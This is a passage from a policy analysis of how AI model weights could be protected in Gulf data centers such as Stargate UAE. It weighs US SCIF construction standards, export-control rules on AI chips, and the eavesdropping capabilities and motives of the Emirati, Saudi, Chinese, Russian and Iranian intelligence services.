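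Ratings can also rise after a building is finished. If that happens at a diplomatic compound, the agency using the SCIF has to survey it against the stricter requirements and record where it falls short. The agency can add alarms and guards, but it can no longer monitor the workers who built it.

### Workers, materials and storage

The center has separate chapters for SCIFs under an ambassador's authority and for other SCIFs abroad. The rules below are for the second group, which fits an industrial site better.

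| Requirement | Category I | Category II | Category III |
|---|---|---|---|
| General construction | US firms and US citizens | Same | Same |
| Finishing work | Top Secret-cleared Americans | Same | Secret-cleared Americans |
| Share of materials that cleared Americans may pick at random from general stock | 25% | 25% | 35% |
| When surveillance of uncleared workers starts | With the SCIF, major utilities or adjacent public and office areas, whichever comes first | Same | With the SCIF or major utilities, whichever comes first |
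| Open storage | Avoid; needs the agency head's approval, round-the-clock staffing and a vault | Avoid; needs the agency head's approval and round-the-clock staffing | Needs round-the-clock staffing |
| Sweep for hidden devices in a new SCIF | Mandatory | If the accrediting official requires it | If the accrediting official requires it |

Finishing work includes closing up walls, hanging and sealing wallboard, fitting trim and painting. These jobs call for a Top Secret clearance because whoever closes a wall is the last person to see what is inside it.

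Random selection serves a similar purpose. A spy service that knows which pallet of wallboard is going into a secure room can tamper with it in advance. If a cleared American picks the pallet himself at the warehouse, the service would have to tamper with much of the stock. The limits of 25% and 35% can rise only if inspectors can check each item. For materials that nobody can inspect, the center lets cleared Americans buy locally if they choose at random among suppliers, typically three or more, give no notice and don't reveal what the material is for. It also advises them not to keep returning to the same shops, since a pattern would make their purchases predictable.

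In all three categories, agencies may not use workers from countries with a critical technical threat rating or buy materials there. The same bans apply to countries on a separate State Department list of prohibited countries. On diplomatic compounds, the ban on workers also covers countries with a critical rating for human intelligence.

Construction surveillance technicians watch uncleared workers. They hold Top Secret clearances and have training in surveillance and the building trades, so they can recognize a pipe that serves no purpose. A site doesn't need them if all the contractors have Top Secret clearances. Every site abroad needs guards, and local guards may search uncleared workers under the supervision of cleared Americans.

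The rules are strict even in Category III, because an agency has to bring in American firms, citizens and surveillance staff wherever it builds. Moving from Category III to Category I changes the clearance level, the share of randomly selected materials, the date surveillance starts and the storage conditions.

### A Gulf data hall under SCIF rules

These rules apply to SCIFs, which hold US government intelligence material, and do not bind commercial data centers. G42, Humain and their American partners can ignore them when they build for private customers. The rules are still a useful benchmark because they show what the US government considers necessary when a foreign state badly wants what is inside a building.

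An American lab that wanted a 200-megawatt hall in Abu Dhabi built to these standards would be a tenant asking someone else's builders to change how they work. Large construction projects in the Gulf usually depend on migrant workers, many from South Asia, employed by several layers of subcontractors.

The strictest rules would be easier to meet than they sound because the secure area is small. At 72 to a rack, the hall's roughly 100,000 GPUs would fill about 1,400 racks. If each rack needs five square meters, including aisles, the racks would take up about 7,000 square meters, roughly one soccer field. Cooling and electrical rooms would add to that, but the strictest rules would still cover only a tiny part of the site.

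Migrant crews could build nearly everything else. They could even install the main power lines and other utilities for the secure hall, as long as surveillance technicians watched the points where the lines entered and the filling of any trenches. In Category I or II, the technicians would also have to watch the construction of neighboring offices. This would take many trained observers, but it seems feasible.

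For work inside the secure area, the lab would need an American firm that used American workers and didn't pass the work on to local subcontractors. The accrediting official can allow foreign workers for general construction at military facilities, but a commercial campus isn't a military facility. Flying in a few hundred electricians and plasterers would be expensive, but it would cost little compared with 100,000 GPUs.

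Other rules are out of a private company's reach at any price:

- **Clearances.** Only the government can grant them, and it does so for government work. A lab could run its own background checks, but these wouldn't draw on the same records.
- **Checks on foreign workers.** If the accrediting official allows foreigners on a site, the site security manager has to check them against police and security files, including the host country's, and against the CIA's indices. A lab has no access to the CIA's files, and the host government would decide what it could see of the others.
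- **Banned nationalities.** A lab can't exclude workers from critical-threat countries if it doesn't know which countries those are. It could guess, and China would be an obvious guess, but it might wrongly turn away thousands of people or miss a country altogether.

The ban on materials raises the same problem. If China has a critical rating, the builder would have to keep Chinese cable, steel and electrical parts out of the secure hall. An ordinary supply chain in the Gulf probably includes many of these materials. A lab could avoid the uncertainty by buying everything for the enclosure in the United States and shipping it under guard, although that would be slow. The rules cover only construction materials, so the servers that hold the weights would still need separate checks.

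Timing may be the biggest obstacle for the first phase of Stargate UAE, because surveillance has to start with construction or earlier. An agency that extends a SCIF into space it hasn't controlled at the Secret level has to carry out what the center calls maximum demolition of the new area, and the converted space then has to be swept for hidden devices. A lab that leased a finished hall and then decided to meet the standard might therefore have to tear out much of what it was paying for. In later phases, the lab could still meet the standard if it decides to do so before construction starts.

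The storage rules were also designed for paper and ordinary computers. Normally, secret material goes into an approved safe when nobody is using it. Model weights stay loaded on thousands of chips day and night, and 1,400 racks cannot be locked in a safe, so the hall would count as open storage. In every category, open storage requires either a cleared American presence around the clock at the host facility or continuous occupation of the SCIF by Americans with access to the intelligence it holds. The alarm response time is five minutes. In Category I, the material would also have to be in a vault, for example one with walls, floor and ceiling of reinforced concrete eight inches thick.

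A data center can meet the requirements for concrete and overnight staffing. It already needs engineers at all hours, and some of them could be Americans whom the lab has vetted. The five-minute response is harder to provide because it depends on whose guards are close enough and whether they may enter the data hall.

The lab would also have to choose a category without seeing the list. The sensible choice is Category I, since even Category III would require the lab to pay for American crews and surveillance. The vault and the sweep would add to the cost, but much less than rebuilding after a wrong guess. A private lab can exceed the standard if its landlord agrees, whereas the National Counterintelligence and Security Center requires a government agency to get a waiver, even if the reason is a higher risk.

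## Why export status, alliance and missile risk are different ratings

Export status, alliances and missile risk have little to do with who can pick up signals from a building, so they are poor evidence of a country's emanation threat rating. A lab that can't see the classified lists might still use them to guess. The UAE would look very safe based on its export status and alliances, because the Commerce Department moved it into the same export group as most of NATO in July 2026 and the US and UAE armed forces work closely together. Someone who had followed only the war news would guess the opposite, because Iran has struck data centers there.

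### Who may receive AI chips in the UAE

Until July 10, the UAE was in two restrictive groups under US export law, one for chemical and biological weapons (D:3) and one for missile technology (D:4). That day, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) removed it from both and added it to Country Group A:5, which consists mostly of US allies. Buyers in A:5 countries can get many sensitive goods, including some military items and satellites, without individual licenses under the Strategic Trade Authorization (STA) exception.

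The UAE's version is narrower. Under the Federal Register rule *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates*, a shipment can use STA, or include AI chips without a license, only if BIS has approved the final recipient and every end user.

| Recipient in the UAE | AI chips | Other goods under STA | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government agencies, including the armed forces | No license | Yes | None |
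| G42 and Core42, its cloud company | No license | No | April 6, 2027 |
| Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, Oracle, xAI and their subsidiaries | No license | Yes | None |
| MGX, a state-backed investment firm | License, with a promise of favorable review | No | Not applicable |
| Other companies, including state-owned ones | License | No | Not applicable |

Anthropic is not among the eight American companies, so it would need a license to ship chips to its own data hall in Abu Dhabi. A company can ask BIS to add it, and the Secretary of Commerce then has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. The State Department keeps the technical threat list, so it could mention a location's rating during that consultation, but the rule doesn't require it to.

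The approval for G42 and Core42 lapses unless BIS gives notice otherwise. BIS expects both to become US companies by April 6, 2027, or to apply to keep their status. The law firm Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule doesn't define what becoming a US company means. A change of shareholders might give American regulators more power over G42, but its data centers would have the same location and neighbors.

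The main security concern in the rule is diversion, the risk that goods end up with someone who isn't allowed to have them. BIS cites the UAE's own export controls and the American export control officer stationed there. That officer could account for every chip in a hall while a spy next door recorded the chips' emanations. The rule doesn't mention emanations or technical spying, and it sets no standard for buildings. Nothing about the surroundings of Stargate UAE changed on July 10, so the rule is no reason to change the location's threat rating.

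The risk of chip diversion can also worsen a country's export status, even if the country is good at keeping spies away from buildings. In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) added a license requirement for AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exemption for American companies that meet reporting rules. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the requirement to a higher-than-normal risk of diversion. Smuggling chips through Singapore doesn't make it easier to intercept emanations from an American data hall there.

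### The AI Diffusion Rule and its security conditions

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was the closest the US government has come to a public ranking of countries for AI data centers. AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), an archived copy, shows three broad tiers:

- The United States and 18 favored partners, such as Britain, Japan and Germany, for which BIS would normally approve chips.
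- Most other countries, including the UAE and Saudi Arabia. BIS would normally approve chips up to a national limit for 2025 to 2027, equivalent to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Assurances between governments could double the limit.
- China and other places under a US arms embargo, plus Macau, for which BIS would normally refuse.

A ranking like this is a poor guide to which governments can eavesdrop. France, Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and Taiwan were all among the favored partners, and all five also appear in Cryptome's reading of the NSA's 1995 list of capable attackers. If that reading is right, a government can be both a trusted buyer of American chips and a capable eavesdropper.

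The Bureau of Industry and Security also attached security conditions to the rule for companies that wanted standing approval to equip foreign data centers. A company could store the weights of the most advanced closed models outside the favored countries only in a facility that a company from those countries owned or operated. An American firm could have kept its weights in an Abu Dhabi data center that it ran itself, but not in one that G42 both owned and ran.

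The weights had to be stored on devices that no other organization used, and the operator had to cap how fast data could leave through every interface. Any interface fast enough to leak the weights within six months could offer only narrow access, such as letting customers run the model. For two terabytes of weights, that threshold is about 127 kilobytes a second. The cap would slow theft over the network, but nobody can apply it to radio signals that the equipment emits unintentionally.

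The conditions also required operators to bar anyone who had worked for the Chinese government, military or intelligence services from entering the data center unescorted. Operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, and an accredited outside assessor had to certify their security controls every year.

The conditions banned windows in the server core and required either a roving guard patrol or a perimeter alarm with a 15-minute response, three times the SCIF limit. BIS also borrowed the sections on perimeter walls, emergency exits and intrusion alarms from the Pentagon's SCIF building criteria, but left out the section on TEMPEST, which calls for a review by a CTTA. Operators had to do their own analysis of the threat from adversaries, without the classified lists that a CTTA would use.

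None of this took effect in practice. According to GAO, companies were due to start complying on May 15, 2025, but BIS announced two days earlier that it would not enforce the rule. BIS formally rescinded it on November 19, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS removed most of the rule's provisions, including the export category for model weights.

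The security conditions are probably gone too, because BIS said it was also rescinding the Diffusion Rule's other regulatory changes. Even if their text survives, the conditions on model weights refer to an export category that no longer exists. Companies that can already receive chips in the UAE without a license would also have no reason to apply for standing approval.

The remaining controls concern who gets to use the chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirms that a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China needs a license for the chips wherever it operates. Since November, exporters have also needed a license if they know the chips will go to a data center that supplies a Chinese company with more than the computing power of about 750 H100s, a tiny fraction of a 200-megawatt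 hall's capacity. This restriction also applies in the UAE, because approval under the July rule doesn't override controls of this type.

Saudi Arabia got no upgrade in export status in July, and Humain still needs licenses, so BIS can attach security conditions to its chips. BIS can't do the same for G42, which needs no license. On paper, Washington now has more say over security in a Saudi data center than in an Emirati one, whichever has the worse threat rating.

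### The argument over the July rule

The administration defends the upgrade as recognition of a military partner. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Eases Export Controls for UAE* (2026) cites the UAE's support for Operation Epic Fury, part of the American war effort against Iran, and its commitment to preventing misuse of US technology. The UAE has also reaffirmed a promise to match its investments at home with investments in American AI infrastructure. The rule makes it easier for the eight American companies to import security equipment, such as thermal cameras, for their data centers.

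Critics object that BIS gave up its leverage. Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026) notes that in November 2025 the Commerce Department approved 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell processors for G42 and Humain, subject to "rigorous security and reporting requirements." G42 can now buy chips without such conditions. The article argues that model weights may become harder to protect from cyber theft, because the US government has less visibility and legal authority in the Gulf. It also finds no new security commitments from the UAE in return.

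*Trump admin export rule benefits UAE firm MGX* (2026) reports that Senator Elizabeth Warren called for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick to testify about the security risks. It also reports that MGX had paid for a $2 billion investment with a digital currency from a company affiliated with President Trump's family.

The critics are right about the leverage, since a license application is one of the few occasions when Washington can demand changes to a foreign data hall. The loss of protection against eavesdropping is harder to judge, because the published Diffusion Rule conditions had no TEMPEST requirement and the full terms of the 2025 licenses aren't public. The bigger loss is probably in physical control, because staff vetting, audits and reporting help establish who can get near the equipment.

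Some safeguards may survive anyway. Morgan Lewis says some UAE companies built compliance programs to satisfy earlier approvals, and it expects those programs to shape what the US government asks of others. BIS can also demand more from G42 before April 2027, although it has no such deadline for the eight American companies. The November rule partly addresses another complaint from Just Security, that Chinese companies could now rent American chips in the UAE without restriction.

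### What a defense partnership covers

The United States named the UAE a Major Defense Partner in September 2024, a status that only India held at the time. The status supports joint training, exercises and military cooperation. Morgan Lewis explains that it differs from the older Major Non-NATO Ally status and doesn't by itself authorize any exports. There is also no sign that it gives an American company in Abu Dhabi the right to search vehicles outside its fence.

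A friendly host can still help by searching the ground outside the fence. If Emirati police agreed to come when the tenant asked, that might be enough for the ground to count as inspectable space. The UAE would also risk losing American chips and military support, which it badly wants, if it were caught eavesdropping on the Americans. The 1993 TEMPEST instruction lists political risks as a factor, so a CTTA could reasonably count that risk in the host's favor.

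Governments other than the host might also listen. Diplomats, engineers and businesspeople from many countries live in Abu Dhabi, and the UAE is on good terms with some of Washington's rivals. Just Security notes that the UAE made no visible concessions on its relations with China or Russia in return for the July upgrade, and mentions G42's reported ties to Huawei. A Chinese or Russian officer who rents an office near a data hall needn't worry about harming the UAE's friendship with Washington, and even a loyal host might lack the staff or equipment to find a passive receiver there.

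### Missiles and antennas

Iranian drones and missiles hit data centers in the UAE and Bahrain early in the 2026 war. According to Just Security, Amazon's servers in both countries went offline in early March and were still offline in July, when missiles hit its Bahrain sites again after a ceasefire collapsed. In April, Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps threatened Stargate UAE in a video. Satellite images suggested in July that construction there was continuing.

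The war may already have eliminated the UAE's cost advantage. Before the war, developers took about 22 months to connect a 100-megawatt data center there, slightly less than in the United States. Just Security assumes a six-month delay, a 10% rise in construction costs other than computing equipment, and yearly war insurance at 0.5% of the capital invested. On those assumptions, a data center in the UAE would earn a lower return than one in the United States. Investors can price missile risk because the damage is visible, but they can't easily price the risk of eavesdropping, which the victim may never discover.

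The two threats also require different access. Iran can fire at Abu Dhabi from more than 200 kilometers away without having anyone in the city, but an eavesdropper has to get an antenna or a tap close to the site.

The State Department's list grades political violence and technical threats separately. A data hall in the middle of a large, well-guarded desert site could therefore be within range of Iranian missiles and still have a low technical threat rating, if the host kept hostile intelligence services away. An American office in a peaceful European capital could have a high technical threat rating if a hostile service rented the floor above.

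Protecting a site against missiles can make eavesdropping easier. If the UAE goes ahead with plans to disperse the campus, a single strike would destroy less, but smaller sites would put the fences closer to the halls, so eavesdroppers could get closer too. Backup copies of the model weights in other countries would survive an attack on Abu Dhabi, but each copy would give thieves another target. Burying a hall is one of the few measures that helps against both threats.

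A strike can also create an opening for spies. The blast can break the shielding around a hall, and the owner will want the hall running again as soon as possible. Repair crews would then be working on walls, power lines and cooling pipes before anyone has had time to vet the crews or bring in enough trained observers.

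## Which intelligence services could collect near a Gulf campus

Intelligence services can exploit an opening like that only if they know how to use it and want what is inside. They are usually assessed by capability, motive and opportunity. The readable parts of the TEMPEST rules use similar criteria. The NSA's 1995 list of attackers was meant to cover governments with the ability and the motive, and the location factor in a review includes how close an attacker can get.

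An intelligence service has the capability to collect emanations if it has the receivers, the analysts and enough knowledge of the target's hardware to turn a faint signal into information. It has a motive if the information is worth the money and effort needed to get it and the risk of being caught. It has the opportunity if it can place a receiver or a tap close enough and leave it there long enough.

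A successful operation needs all three, but they don't have to come from the same government. The host state has the best access to the ground around a campus, while a foreign service may have better equipment. The two could work together, or the host could deliberately ignore the foreign service's collection.

### DarkMatter and Project Raven

The best-documented Emirati spying operation is Project Raven, a hacking unit staffed largely by Americans. An American company, CyberPoint, first did the work under US export licenses. In late 2015 and early 2016, the UAE government moved its contracts to DarkMatter, an Emirati company. According to the State Department's *Proposed Charging Letter* (2023), filed as an exhibit in a civil suit, DarkMatter lacked the expertise to hack and got it partly by hiring CyberPoint's managers. Many people on the CyberPoint team had worked for US intelligence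 agencies. The new group kept the same building and terminals.

Over 18 months, the group built two more capable systems, Karma and Karma 2, which could break into a smartphone without its owner tapping anything, according to the Justice Department's account in HSToday's *Three Former U.S. Intelligence Community and Military Personnel*. The phones' software supplier issued updates in 2016 and 2017 that limited both systems, but they still worked on phones with older software. The State Department counted thousands of targets worldwide, including computers in the United States. A 2019 Reuters investigation had already described the unit and named activists, diplomats and foreign leaders among its targets, according to CyberScoop's *Former US intelligence operatives charged with helping UAE hack rivals, Americans*.

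The case never went to trial. In September 2021 three former managers, Marc Baier, Ryan Adams and Daniel Gericke, signed a deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors don't pursue the charges as long as the defendants keep to its terms. They paid $1,685,000. Fox Business' *Ex-US intelligence operatives in UAE hacking case to cooperate with FBI* reports that they also agreed to cooperate with federal prosecutors. Baier admitted the facts under oath. In June 2022 he accepted a three-year ban on arms-export activities in a separate settlement with the State Department, without admitting or denying anything.

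In the charging letter, the State Department described the hacking tools as systems that exploit information "from the electromagnetic spectrum." This is the standard wording of an export category that covers many kinds of intelligence equipment, so it doesn't necessarily refer to TEMPEST. Nothing else in the letter suggests that DarkMatter collected emanations.

The case shows that the UAE could buy a capability it lacked and have it working within about two years. Emanation specialists are probably scarcer than hackers, but the country has some relevant science of its own. Abu Dhabi's state-funded Technology Innovation Institute has a research center for directed energy, a field that requires a good understanding of electromagnetics. The center makes it hard to assume that the UAE couldn't acquire the skills, though it isn't evidence of spying.

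### Saudi recruits and commercial spyware

Saudi Arabia's best-known spying case relied on insiders. According to US prosecutors, in 2014 and 2015 Saudi officials recruited two Twitter employees to identify the people behind accounts critical of the kingdom. Ali Alzabarah, an engineer, looked up data on more than 6,000 accounts. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and $300,000.

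Alzabarah flew to Saudi Arabia in December 2015, soon after Twitter confronted him, and has never stood trial. Abouammo's lawyers argued that he had only been doing his job, but in August 2022 a San Francisco jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, among other charges. A judge sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. An appeals court upheld the convictions in 2024 but ordered a new sentencing. The Supreme Court later agreed to hear a dispute over where prosecutors could try him for falsifying a record, a charge separate from acting as an agent.

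Saudi Arabia has also reportedly used Pegasus, phone spyware made by the Israeli company NSO Group. In December 2020 Citizen Lab, a research group at the University of Toronto, reported that Pegasus had infected the phones of 36 people at the broadcaster Al Jazeera. It linked one of the operators to the Saudi government and another to the Emirati government, both with medium confidence. Both governments denied misusing the spyware when further allegations appeared in 2021. In January 2026 England's High Court ordered Saudi Arabia to pay more than £3 million to Ghanem Al-Masarir, a Saudi satirist in London, after finding that the kingdom or its agents were responsible for hacking his phones.

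The Twitter case is the more worrying of the two for a data center, because a service that recruited an administrator could get an encryption key within hours, without using antennas.

### From hacked phones to intercepted signals

None of these cases involves emanations, and there seems to be no public record of either Gulf state collecting them. The hacking and recruitment are good evidence of motive, because both governments wanted private information badly enough to target American companies or servers on American soil. This suggests that the fact that a data hall is American wouldn't by itself deter them.

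Phone hacking and the recruitment of employees are much weaker evidence that a service can collect emanations. Hacking a phone depends on finding mistakes in software, and recruiting an employee depends on money or pressure, so neither gives a service practice in separating one chip's signal from the noise of 100,000 others. A service that is good at hacking also has less reason to try emanation collection, which is harder, unless the campus's network defenses are very strong.

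The lack of public cases is also weak evidence that a service isn't collecting. Passive collection leaves no trace, and a government that discovered it would probably keep the discovery secret. Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 20% chance that a given service collects emanations, and a 2% chance that the public would have heard about it if so. Hearing nothing should lower the first estimate only to about 19.7%. These numbers are invented, but any reasonable choice would also produce a small drop. The officials who set the ratings may have better evidence, so outsiders can't infer a low rating from the lack of public cases.

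### The security adviser's company

In the UAE, the state's intelligence services and the owner of the campus are unusually closely linked. Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, the president's brother, became national security adviser in 2016. According to Outlook India's *Who Is Sheikh Tahnoon Bin Zayed?*, he also chairs G42, the investment firm MGX and the council that develops Abu Dhabi's AI policy. G42's parent company is Royal Group, a private firm owned by Tahnoon, according to EnterpriseAM's *G42’s China-focused fund is now run by Lunate*.

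*U.S. AI Statecraft* (Chavez, 2025) reports that G42 owns and funds Stargate UAE, while OpenAI and other American companies are expected to operate the models and cloud services. Emirati intelligence could therefore ask G42 for access to the area near the racks, though no public evidence shows that it has done so. G42 has faced spying allegations over its ties to a phone app that was identified as spyware, according to the Associated Press (2024). Its chief executive, Peng Xiao, previously had links to DarkMatter, according to NDTV's *Inside The Secret CIA Mission That Cleared UAE's Path*.

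US officials have worried more about G42's links to China. In the most serious allegation, US intelligence agencies reportedly learned in 2022 that G42 had given technology to the Chinese company Huawei, and that China's military used it to extend the range of its PL-15 and PL-17 air-to-air missiles. The Financial Times published the story in October 2025. Its sources said the technology included software to optimize the missiles' flight, according to Middle East Eye's *UAE firm provided technology for China to upgrade missiles*, but it was unclear whether G42 knew about the military use, and the UAE may not have broken any law. G42 called the claims "false and defamatory allegations," as quoted in The Week's *UAE allegedly gave China the key PL-15 missile tech* (2025). Even the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington research institute that wants tighter controls, described the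 report as unconfirmed in *New Tech Transfer Between UAE and China* (2025).

In November 2023 the New York Times reported that the CIA had issued a classified report on Xiao. The next month, according to Fortune (2023), Xiao said that G42 would phase out purchases of Huawei hardware, which had included servers for its data centers. In January 2024 a US House committee alleged that G42 had ties to China's military, which G42 "categorically" denied, according to Space War.

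By February 2024, Xiao was telling Bloomberg that G42 had sold all its Chinese investments (*Abu Dhabi AI Firm G42 to Pare Back China Presence*, 2024). The company also said it had had a strategy of not engaging with Chinese companies since 2022. That is hard to reconcile with EnterpriseAM's report that G42 launched a $10 billion Shanghai-based technology fund that year.

Management of the fund later passed to Lunate, an asset manager owned by International Holding Company, which Sheikh Tahnoon also chairs. At that point the fund reportedly still held stakes in Chinese firms such as ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. G42 may well have cut its own ties, but its chairman kept an interest in Chinese technology through another company.

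According to a Wall Street Journal investigation summarized in The Jerusalem Post's *Secret CIA mission reportedly boosted US-UAE AI cooperation*, the CIA sent a senior officer, Jonny Gannon, to Abu Dhabi under diplomatic cover in 2023 to judge whether G42 could be trusted. Gannon eventually told Emirati officials what changes Washington wanted, and G42 replaced Chinese equipment and accepted outside checks. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024.

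The investigation is less reassuring than it sounds, because a company that learns what its examiners found can fix those problems without changing its loyalties. By contrast, China's state-run Global Times (环球时报) argued in *无孔不入的间谍！美国媒体这篇报道，应引起警觉* (2026) that the Americans had watched G42 closely and confirmed nothing beyond ordinary business with China. Beijing has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but the disputed missile report is the only published evidence against it.

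The same commentary describes the CIA's methods, which included using intercepted communications and information from G42's employees. This is one of the best public examples of a foreign service operating in Abu Dhabi, and the target was a company chaired by the UAE's national security adviser. The UAE may have tolerated more from a close partner than it would from others, but it would be rash to assume that the Chinese or Russian services can't do the same.

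Humain is just as close to the top of the Saudi state, because Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman chairs it. Chavez expects Humain to own and operate the computing equipment in its Nvidia-powered data centers, while Amazon would run the servers and cloud services in a separate Saudi zone. An Emirati or Saudi insider could probably reach the machines more easily in a hall run by the host than in one run by Amazon.

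Saudi Arabia also has technology ties to China. Huawei opened a cloud region in Riyadh in 2023, and a venture fund of Aramco, the state oil company, invested in the Chinese AI developer Zhipu in 2024, months before the United States put Zhipu on a trade blacklist. These are ordinary commercial ties for a country that sells much of its oil to China. They give Chinese engineers and executives a reason to be in Riyadh, which bears on China's opportunity to collect intelligence there, but they aren't evidence that any of them spies.

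### Foreign services on Emirati ground

China's military may have had a presence in the UAE both with and without the government's knowledge. Middle East Eye's *US intelligence assessed Chinese military was hosted at base in UAE* cites two anonymous former senior US officials who said Washington had concluded around 2020 that Chinese troops were at Zayed Military City in Abu Dhabi. The US had asked to enter part of the base and been refused. The officials worried that the troops could gather intelligence on American forces in the country, but wouldn't explain how the US knew about the troops or what the troops were doing. The Emirati and Chinese embassies didn't respond to the outlet. It is unclear whether any Chinese troops remain.

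The other site is Khalifa Port, about 50 miles north of the city of Abu Dhabi. In spring 2021, US intelligence agencies began to suspect that China was secretly building a military facility there, inside a container terminal run by the Chinese shipping company Cosco. The Emirati government seemed unaware of the military purpose, according to a Wall Street Journal report extracted in Daily Alert. Construction stopped after US officials visited. The UAE embassy in Washington denied that there had ever been a plan to host a Chinese base "or outpost of any kind," according to The New Arab's *Work on suspected 'Chinese military base' in UAE abandoned after US intervention*.

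In 2023, leaked US intelligence documents indicated that work had resumed, including on a walled perimeter around a storage site for the Chinese military. The South China Morning Post reported that Emirati officials had found no evidence for the original claim. According to CSIS's *Dire Straits*, the Pentagon lists the UAE among the countries where China's military has considered locating a facility.

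If both accounts are right, the UAE knowingly gave Chinese troops space on one base and failed to notice what China was building at a port. Either would increase the risk to a nearby data hall, because the UAE could keep Americans out of a site it had agreed to host, and it would be unlikely to notice a small receiver if it had missed a construction project. But the evidence comes almost entirely from US intelligence, mostly through anonymous officials. It concerns bases, and no report mentions equipment for collecting emanations.

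Iran has also been able to do business in the UAE, where its Revolutionary Guards acquired Chinese satellite communications equipment through a local company in late 2025, according to documents obtained by the Financial Times and described by Israel Hayom (2026). The branch of the Guards that bought the equipment later fired missiles at the UAE, so the government had good reason to stop the purchase if it knew about it. An agent who can buy military-grade equipment through a local company could presumably also rent an office.

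Iran also reportedly acquired a Chinese-built spy satellite in late 2024 and used it to watch American bases, though Beijing denies the story, according to Prothom Alo's *Iran used Chinese spy satellite to target US bases, FT reports*. The satellite's pictures could show where a data hall's walls and generators are, but they would not capture the signals leaking from the servers.

Russia has the clearest public history of spying on office machines. In 1984 the NSA found Soviet implants in typewriters at the US embassy in Moscow that sensed magnetic changes as the keys moved and sent the text out by radio. The Soviets had to tamper with the typewriters, so this wasn't purely passive collection, but they also needed a good understanding of what a machine's magnetic fields reveal. The Cipher Brief opinion article *Security will be a Critical Aspect of New AI Center* argues that American involvement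 makes the Abu Dhabi campus a more attractive target for Russia's services, though its examples are mostly of hacking.

The table applies the three factors to emanation collection near a campus. Most of the entries are inferences from public facts.

| Service | Capability | Motive | Opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, at home | Not shown; could probably buy it | Disputed | Very high |
| Saudi Arabia, at home | Not shown; could probably buy it | Disputed | Very high |
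| China | Likely; legible on Cryptome's copy of the 1995 list of attackers | Very strong | Good, through business and possibly military ties |
| Russia | Likely, given its history | Strong | Fair in the UAE, less clear in Saudi Arabia |
| Iran | Unknown | Strong, though it may prefer to destroy the site | Fair before the war, probably worse now |

A thief could use stolen weights without owning a large data center. Two terabytes of weights fit in the memory of a single server with eight of Nvidia's GB300-generation chips. One or two smuggled servers would let Iran's engineers run and study a stolen model, but not serve it to millions of people.

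### Whether a host would spy on its own campus

The two host governments have the best opportunity to collect, so the threat they pose depends largely on whether they have a motive. The argument that they don't is that getting caught would endanger their investment. The UAE is paying for Stargate UAE, which Chavez estimates could cost about $14.4 billion, and it would lose its tenants if they caught it stealing. Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025), in *How to Gauge Whether Trump's AI Chip Deals With Gulf Countries*, point out that AI chips need replacing every three to five years. Washington could cut off new ones, which would soon leave the campus full of obsolete hardware.

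But a host government might value the model weights more than the rent from the campus. The UAE and Saudi Arabia both develop their own AI models and want to depend less on anyone else's. A leading American model would save them years of work. Just Security's *What Comes Next After Trump's AI Deals in the Gulf* warns that the Gulf states might try to seize the chips if AI became important enough to them. Seized chips would hold no usable model if the weights were encrypted and the tenant destroyed the keys in time. A government considering seizure would therefore have a reason to get the keys beforehand.

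The host could also let China put equipment in a building near the campus in return for investment, weapons or technology. The host would never have to handle the weights itself. One of the former officials who spoke to Middle East Eye compared the reported arrangement at Zayed Military City to deals in which East Asian countries had hosted Chinese troops in return for financial support. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Notes from the UAE* (2025), written after a trip sponsored by the UAE embassy, acknowledges that many US lawmakers and analysts had feared that model weights could reach Chinese entities through G42. Its author thinks opinion in Washington has since turned in the UAE's favor.

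The disagreement is about how likely the host is to get caught. A host's stake in a campus deters it from spying only in proportion to that chance, which is lower for passive collection than for any other method. If the chance of discovery is 1%, the expected loss on a $14.4 billion campus is $144 million, well below the $1 billion that the SL5 draft assumes a state might spend to steal weights. The host would have to stand to lose more than $100 billion for the risk to outweigh a $1 billion prize.

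The UAE might lose that much if it lost American military support while Iran was firing missiles at it, so the defense relationship is probably a stronger deterrent than the campus. But Emirati leaders have some reason to doubt that Washington would withdraw that support. US prosecutors charged three former managers over Project Raven, but neither DarkMatter nor the UAE government. The Commerce Department moved the UAE into its most favored export group less than five years after the settlement.

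The concentration of power in Abu Dhabi could also discourage spying on the campus. In many countries, a spy agency could decide to steal from a foreign tenant without considering the economic damage, which would be another ministry's problem. Sheikh Tahnoon oversees both national security and the company that would lose the business, so he would bear the loss himself. He is better placed than most security chiefs to see that spying on the campus is a bad deal, provided he continues to value the American partnership more than the model.

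The host's stake gives it a reason to look for Chinese and Russian receivers, though it doesn't restrain China or Russia. The UAE would probably search hard for Iranian agents, but searching the offices of Chinese companies would be much more awkward because China is one of its largest trading partners.

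## Who controls the land around a campus

A typical large campus in the Gulf is big enough for distance to make interception impractical. But if a tenant suspects that someone has hidden a receiver near its data hall, searching for it requires legal authority, and most of that authority belongs to the host country.

The clearest public guidance on inspectable space, which can rest on either distance or authority, is a 2001 U.S. Air Force manual. It has probably been superseded, since a 2007 instruction cites a document with the same title under a new number. According to the manual, inspectable space is the area where the risk of discovery is high enough to deter an attacker, though an attack may still be possible. Under its guidance, security staff imagine managing a spy who has three to five years of experience and a set of expensive receivers, and consider how much risk they would take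 with that person.

By this logic, exposed land outside the fence can also count as inspectable space. Open desert fits well because a van parked there for hours would be easy to notice. But receivers have become smaller and cheaper since 2001, and a spy who can leave one behind is at risk for only a few minutes.

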